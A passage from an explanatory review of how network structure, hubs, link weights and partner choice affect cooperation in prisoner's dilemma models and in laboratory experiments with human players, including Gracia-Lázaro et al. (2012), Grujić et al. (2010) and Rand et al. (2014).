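Wang, Yi and colleagues (2025) apply a similar idea to hubs in *Evolutionary dynamics of pairwise and group cooperation in heterogeneous social networks*. They give each link a weight of 1 divided by the product of its two players' degrees. A link between two hubs that each have 50 neighbours has a weight of 1/2,500, while a link between two players that each have two neighbours has a weight of 1/4. Under death–birth updating and averaged payoffs, these weights allowed heterogeneous networks to favour cooperation at lower ratios than homogeneous ones. The hubs keep all their links, but players with few neighbours interact mostly with one another.

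### Networks that work at any ratio above 1

Cooperation produces no net gain unless b/c is above 1, so the best possible threshold is just above 1. Under weak selection, a strong enough link between special partners brings the threshold close to 1, as the formula above shows. When all links are equally strong, large clusters of joined stars lower it only to about 1.5. In *Promoters of cooperation in evolutionary games*, Svoboda and Chatterjee (2025) constructed networks that favour cooperation for each b/c above 1 and each strength of selection. This includes b/c = 1.05, where the temptation T is 21 and S is −20. Each network works over a range of ratios and selection strengths, so the result doesn't depend on exact values.

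Chowdhury (2026), in *Protected domains and cooperative invasion on weighted networks*, describes that construction as a growing network with death–birth updating, accumulated payoffs and fitness that increases exponentially with payoff. Chowdhury's own result uses birth–death updating and averaged payoffs. Under that combination, no regular network with equal link weights favours cooperation when selection is weak. The result is that, on any network with at least six players and a path that passes through each player once, link weights can be chosen to bring the threshold as close to 1 as desired.

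The weights protect certain players from replacement. A protected player sends its strategy to a neighbour, but that neighbour sends most of its offspring elsewhere, so it rarely replaces the protected player. On a path of six players, two protected players each gain two followers. Once each group has a single strategy, a cooperating group earns about b − c per player and a defecting group earns about 0. The groups then compete much as two joined stars do, but the lone cooperator no longer incurs a large penalty for taking over the first group.

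No player on this path has more than two neighbours, so protection from replacement doesn't require a hub. Under birth–death updating with equal weights, a hub is the player most likely to be replaced. In a star with 20 leaves and no selection, the leaves together reproduce 20 times as often as the hub, and their offspring always replace the hub. The hub's offspring replaces any particular leaf only one time in 20, so the hub is replaced 400 times as often as each leaf.

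Smaller networks offer less protection. If a newcomer is equally likely to start anywhere, adjusting the link weights can bring the threshold close to 3 on a ring of four players, 1.5 on a ring of five and 7 on a path of five, but no lower. If newcomers instead arise as mutants among the offspring, they appear most often where players are replaced most often, and rarely in a protected position. The path of five then never favours cooperation under weak selection, although longer paths can still approach a threshold of 1. Getting close to 1 requires extreme differences between link weights. Most reproduction then replaces a player with another of the same strategy, so a takeover can take a very long time.

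## Do people in hubs cooperate more?

In the largest laboratory test, people with many neighbours cooperated no more than people with few. They mostly responded to how much their neighbours had cooperated and to their own last choice. In simulations, the feedback that lets cooperators take over hubs depends on players copying high earners, so it had little chance to operate in this experiment. But the test is weakened because players could not see the large total earnings that make hubs influential in the models.

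### A lattice against a heterogeneous network

*Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment with 1,229 students aged 17 and 18 from 42 schools in Aragón, Spain. The researchers randomly placed 625 of them on a lattice, where everyone had four neighbours, and 604 on a heterogeneous network, where students had between 2 and 16 neighbours. The students played over the internet for money, without knowing who their neighbours were. Each round, they chose one of two colours, one for cooperating and the other for defecting, and their choice applied to all their neighbours.

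Two cooperators received 7 units each, a defector who met a cooperator received 10, and every other payoff was 0. Dividing by 7 gives T = 1.43 and S = 0, so this was the weak game. The students played 51 rounds with the same neighbours and then 59 rounds in which their neighbours changed every time.

With fixed neighbours, cooperation began at about 60 per cent, fell quickly to 40 and then slowly to about 30. The curves for the two networks were nearly identical. When neighbours changed every round, cooperation was low from the start.

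Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues found no significant relation between a player's degree and how often they cooperated. Among players with few neighbours, cooperation may have fallen slightly as degree rose, mainly in the rounds with changing neighbours.

They caution that the network had few hubs. Their degree distribution implies that only about 17 of the 604 players had ten or more neighbours. If those 17 cooperated 30 per cent of the time on average, the standard error of that average would be at most 11 percentage points. The experiment could therefore have missed a modest difference between hubs and other players, but probably not the almost universal cooperation among hubs that simulations with accumulated payoffs produce at this temptation.

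### What people responded to

An earlier experiment had cast doubt on the idea that people copy their best-scoring neighbour. In *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010) put 169 university students on a lattice with eight neighbours each and used the same payoffs, in euro cents. When they simulated this copying on the same lattice, cooperation ended either at zero or close to 100 per cent, but among the students it settled at around 20 per cent.

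More than 70 per cent of the students' choices matched what their best-scoring neighbour had just done, but with only two options, many matches occur by chance. When Grujić and colleagues shuffled the students' positions on the lattice a thousand times, keeping each student's sequence of choices, they found about as many matches.

The students' choices better fitted a different rule, which Grujić and colleagues call moody conditional cooperation. Students who had just cooperated were more likely to cooperate again if more of their neighbours had cooperated. Students who had just defected were unlikely to cooperate, and no more likely if more of their neighbours had. In the second run with fixed neighbours, 91 of the 169 students followed this rule, 69 defected always or most of the time, and nine cooperated always or most of the time.

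Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues found the same pattern on both their networks. The table shows the chance of cooperating in the next round, estimated from straight lines fitted to the students' choices.

| Network and last choice | No neighbours cooperated | All neighbours cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| Lattice, cooperated | 46% | 58% |
| Lattice, defected | 35% | 20% |
| Heterogeneous, cooperated | 48% | 60% |
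| Heterogeneous, defected | 31% | 28% |

These chances depend on the share of neighbours who cooperate, not on how many neighbours a player has. Suppose everyone on the heterogeneous network followed the fitted lines and saw the average share of cooperators, c, among their neighbours. Cooperation would then settle where

c = c(0.475 + 0.126c) + (1 − c)(0.309 − 0.027c),

which gives about 39 per cent. The same calculation for the lattice gives 37 per cent. Actual cooperation ended lower, at about 30 per cent, and Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues suggest that some conditional cooperators gradually turned into defectors.

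*Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) had predicted that the network would not affect the level of cooperation. In its simulations, populations of cooperators, defectors and moody conditional cooperators cooperated as much on very different networks as in a well-mixed population.

Under conditional cooperation, neighbours don't copy a high-earning hub, so the hub feedback loses that step. A hub still affects its neighbours, but only weakly. For a leaf with two neighbours, one of them a hub, the hub cooperating instead of defecting raises the leaf's chance of cooperating by about 6 percentage points if the leaf has just cooperated, and lowers it by about 1 point if the leaf has just defected.

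The hub's own cooperation is also less secure than under proportional imitation. Even a cooperator whose neighbours all cooperate has a 40 per cent chance of defecting in the next round, based on the fitted lines.

### Earnings the players could not see

After each round, the students saw their neighbours' choices and rescaled earnings. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues divided each neighbour's earnings by that neighbour's degree and multiplied the result by the viewer's own degree, so that nobody could work out how many links a neighbour had.

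Suppose a cooperating hub has 16 neighbours, 12 of whom cooperate, so it earns 84 units. A neighbour with two links would see this as 84/16 × 2 = 10.5 units. If that neighbour defected against two cooperators, it would earn 20 units and appear to have done better than the hub, although the hub earned more than four times as much.

At T = 1.43, simulations produce widespread cooperation on scale-free networks when players compare accumulated payoffs, but hardly any when they compare averaged ones. The students were paid for their accumulated payoffs but saw their neighbours ranked by averaged payoffs, so imitation models would predict little advantage from hubs in this experiment too. The students' choices did not depend on the differences in earnings they saw, but that doesn't show how they would have reacted to seeing a hub's accumulated payoff.

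Later evidence suggests that visible earnings do affect people. In *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, Grujić and Lenaerts (2020) had 144 people play 50 rounds in groups of 16, each person with four neighbours on a lattice. Eighty of them saw their neighbours' choices and total earnings, and the other 64 saw only the choices. The payoffs were 6 for a defector who met a cooperator, 5 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for a cooperator who met a defector, which correspond to T = 1.25 and S = −0.25 on the scale used here.

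Grujić and Lenaerts estimate that a ten-point gap in earnings was linked to odds of switching about 1.9 times as high when people could see earnings, and 1.3 times as high when they could not. They also estimate that visible earnings made cooperation slightly less likely, although the two groups' overall distributions of cooperation did not differ significantly. Their statistics treat all 7,200 choices as independent even though the same 144 people made them, so the evidence is weaker than the very small p-values suggest.

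Grujić and Lenaerts accept that a stronger emotional reaction to unequal earnings could also explain the difference. If people were imitating, this reaction would tend to spread defection on a lattice, because defectors there earned more than cooperators. On a network with hubs, where a cooperator can have the highest total earnings, it might spread cooperation instead. Their experiment could not test this because everyone had four neighbours.

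### Fixed networks that sustained cooperation

Fixed networks sometimes support cooperation among people. Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014), in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, tested the rule from fixation studies that selection favours cooperation when b/c is greater than k, the number of neighbours. They arranged players in rings and linked each player to the nearest ones on both sides. A cooperator gave up 10 points per neighbour, and each neighbour received 20, 40 or 60 points. After every round, players saw their neighbours' choices and total earnings.

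In a first experiment, 109 people at Yale University played 50 rounds with two neighbours each and a benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) of 6. Cooperation stayed high when their neighbours were fixed and declined when positions changed every round. A second experiment, with 1,163 people recruited online, combined three b/c ratios with three numbers of neighbours and lasted 15 rounds.

| b/c | T | S | Rings where b/c exceeds k |
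|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | −1 | none |
| 4 | 1.33 | −0.33 | 2 neighbours |
| 6 | 1.2 | −0.2 | 2 or 4 neighbours |

Cooperation levelled off in the second half of the game on rings where b/c exceeded k, but kept falling on the others. Cooperators formed clusters only where b/c exceeded k, and defectors there no longer earned significantly more than cooperators.

Rand and colleagues offer an explanation that does not require copying. When b/c is greater than k, a cooperator gains more from a single cooperating neighbour than it loses by helping all k neighbours. People willing to cooperate as long as they don't lose by it would therefore keep cooperating.

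None of this tests hubs, because everyone on a ring has the same degree, so nobody can earn more by playing more games than others do. Comparing a ring where each person has two neighbours with one where each has six compares whole networks, not positions within one. Some of the payoffs would suit a test of hubs, though. At b/c = 6, a cooperating hub with 16 neighbours, half of them cooperators, would earn 8b − 16c = 32c, while a defecting leaf with two cooperating neighbours would earn 2b = 12c. At b/c = 2, the hub would earn nothing and the leaf 4c. With accumulated payoffs, theory predicts that the hub is safe from such a leaf only in the first case.

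Rand and colleagues say that most earlier experiments failed to sustain cooperation because they did not meet the condition. In the 2010 lattice experiment, for example, the payoffs were equivalent to a ratio of 5.67, but each player had eight neighbours. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues used the same payoffs with four neighbours on the lattice and about three on average on the heterogeneous network. Both networks met the condition, but cooperation still fell. Rand and colleagues object that this experiment ran each network only once, which gives two independent observations, and that school students may experiment more than older players.

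Grujić and Lenaerts' results are harder to dismiss on those grounds. They ran nine separate groups, mostly of university students, with b/c = 5 and four neighbours per participant. Cooperation still fell to between 30 and 40 per cent, and they conclude that the condition may need revision.

However, their payoffs left almost no margin for random switching, which breaks up clusters of cooperators and so raises the ratio that cooperation needs. On Rand and colleagues' successful rings, cooperators surrounded by cooperators defected 5.1 per cent of the time. Rand and colleagues calculate that, at that rate, players with four neighbours need a ratio above 4.99. Slightly more random switching would have put a ratio of 5 below the threshold.

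### Influential people on hubs

Another experiment tested whether people on hubs can influence everyone else in a network. Neuroscience News' *Oxytocin Spreads Cooperation in Social Networks* describes a prisoner's dilemma with 204 players, in which the players on central nodes received a nasal spray of either oxytocin, a hormone associated with trust, or a placebo. Li, Wu and colleagues (2023) report in *Data-driven evolutionary game models for the spread of fairness and cooperation* that each group had three central players with eight neighbours each and nine other players with four each. After each round of the dilemma, players could pay to punish neighbours who had defected.

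Giving oxytocin to the central players raised cooperation in the whole group. Based on their model, Li and colleagues attribute this to a stronger dislike of unequal outcomes, which made people more willing to punish defectors. A central player can threaten eight neighbours with punishment, so a change in a few people's behaviour affects much of the group.

This shows that who occupies the central positions can matter, but it doesn't show that central positions make people cooperate. Every group had the same network, so the experiment could not compare unequal degrees with equal ones. Punishment also changes the incentives, so the theoretical prediction depends on more than T and S. Each player's payoff was an average over their games, which removes the hub's usual advantage in earnings.

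*Coordination of network heterogeneity and individual preferences promotes collective fairness* reports a similar result for the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and neither gets anything if the other rejects the split. The experimenters first identified people who insisted on fair offers. When these people held the well-connected positions, offers became fairer across the network.

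### When people choose their partners

Cooperators can also become well connected because others want to play with them. In *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*, Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011) found that cooperation stayed high when players could change their links often, but failed when they could rarely change them. Players tended to cut links to defectors and form new ones with cooperators. The benefit-to-cost ratio was 2, so T = 2 and S = −1.

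At these payoffs, a cooperator with four cooperating and four defecting partners earns 4 − 4 = 0. If it can cut its links to the defectors, it earns 4, and each new cooperating partner adds 1. A defector loses 2 for every cooperating partner who leaves. As in the hub feedback, cooperators' incomes rise and defectors' fall, but here the cause is changing links rather than copying.

*Inequality and cooperation in social networks* (Melamed, Simpson and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment on partner choice among 1,080 people in 40 networks. Players began with about four partners each and could give each partner up to 50 units per round. In the standard version, the experimenters doubled every gift, so a choice between giving everything and giving nothing again has T = 2 and S = −1. Every three rounds, players could drop one partner and propose a link to someone new, which formed only if that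 person agreed.

Cooperation rose quickly. In the standard version with equal starting wealth, players gave an average of about 42 of the 50 units in the last four rounds. This average excludes people who had lost all their partners, which eventually happened to 15.5 per cent of participants across the experiment. Players dropped partners mainly for giving little and preferred new partners who were generous and wealthy.

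The prospect of new partners may also weaken the conditional cooperation seen on fixed networks. Jordan, Rand and colleagues (2013) suggest in *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* that starting to cooperate can make sense even when many current neighbours defect, because it may attract better ones.

Partner choice can also create unequal degrees. In the model from *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties*, the spread of degrees widened as soon as players could change their links, including at T = 2 and S = −1. In Melamed and colleagues' experiment, degrees became more unequal when gifts from wealthy players were worth more to their partners than gifts from poorer ones. In that case, wealthy players kept more of their partners, so the best-connected people owed their positions to wealth as well as cooperation.
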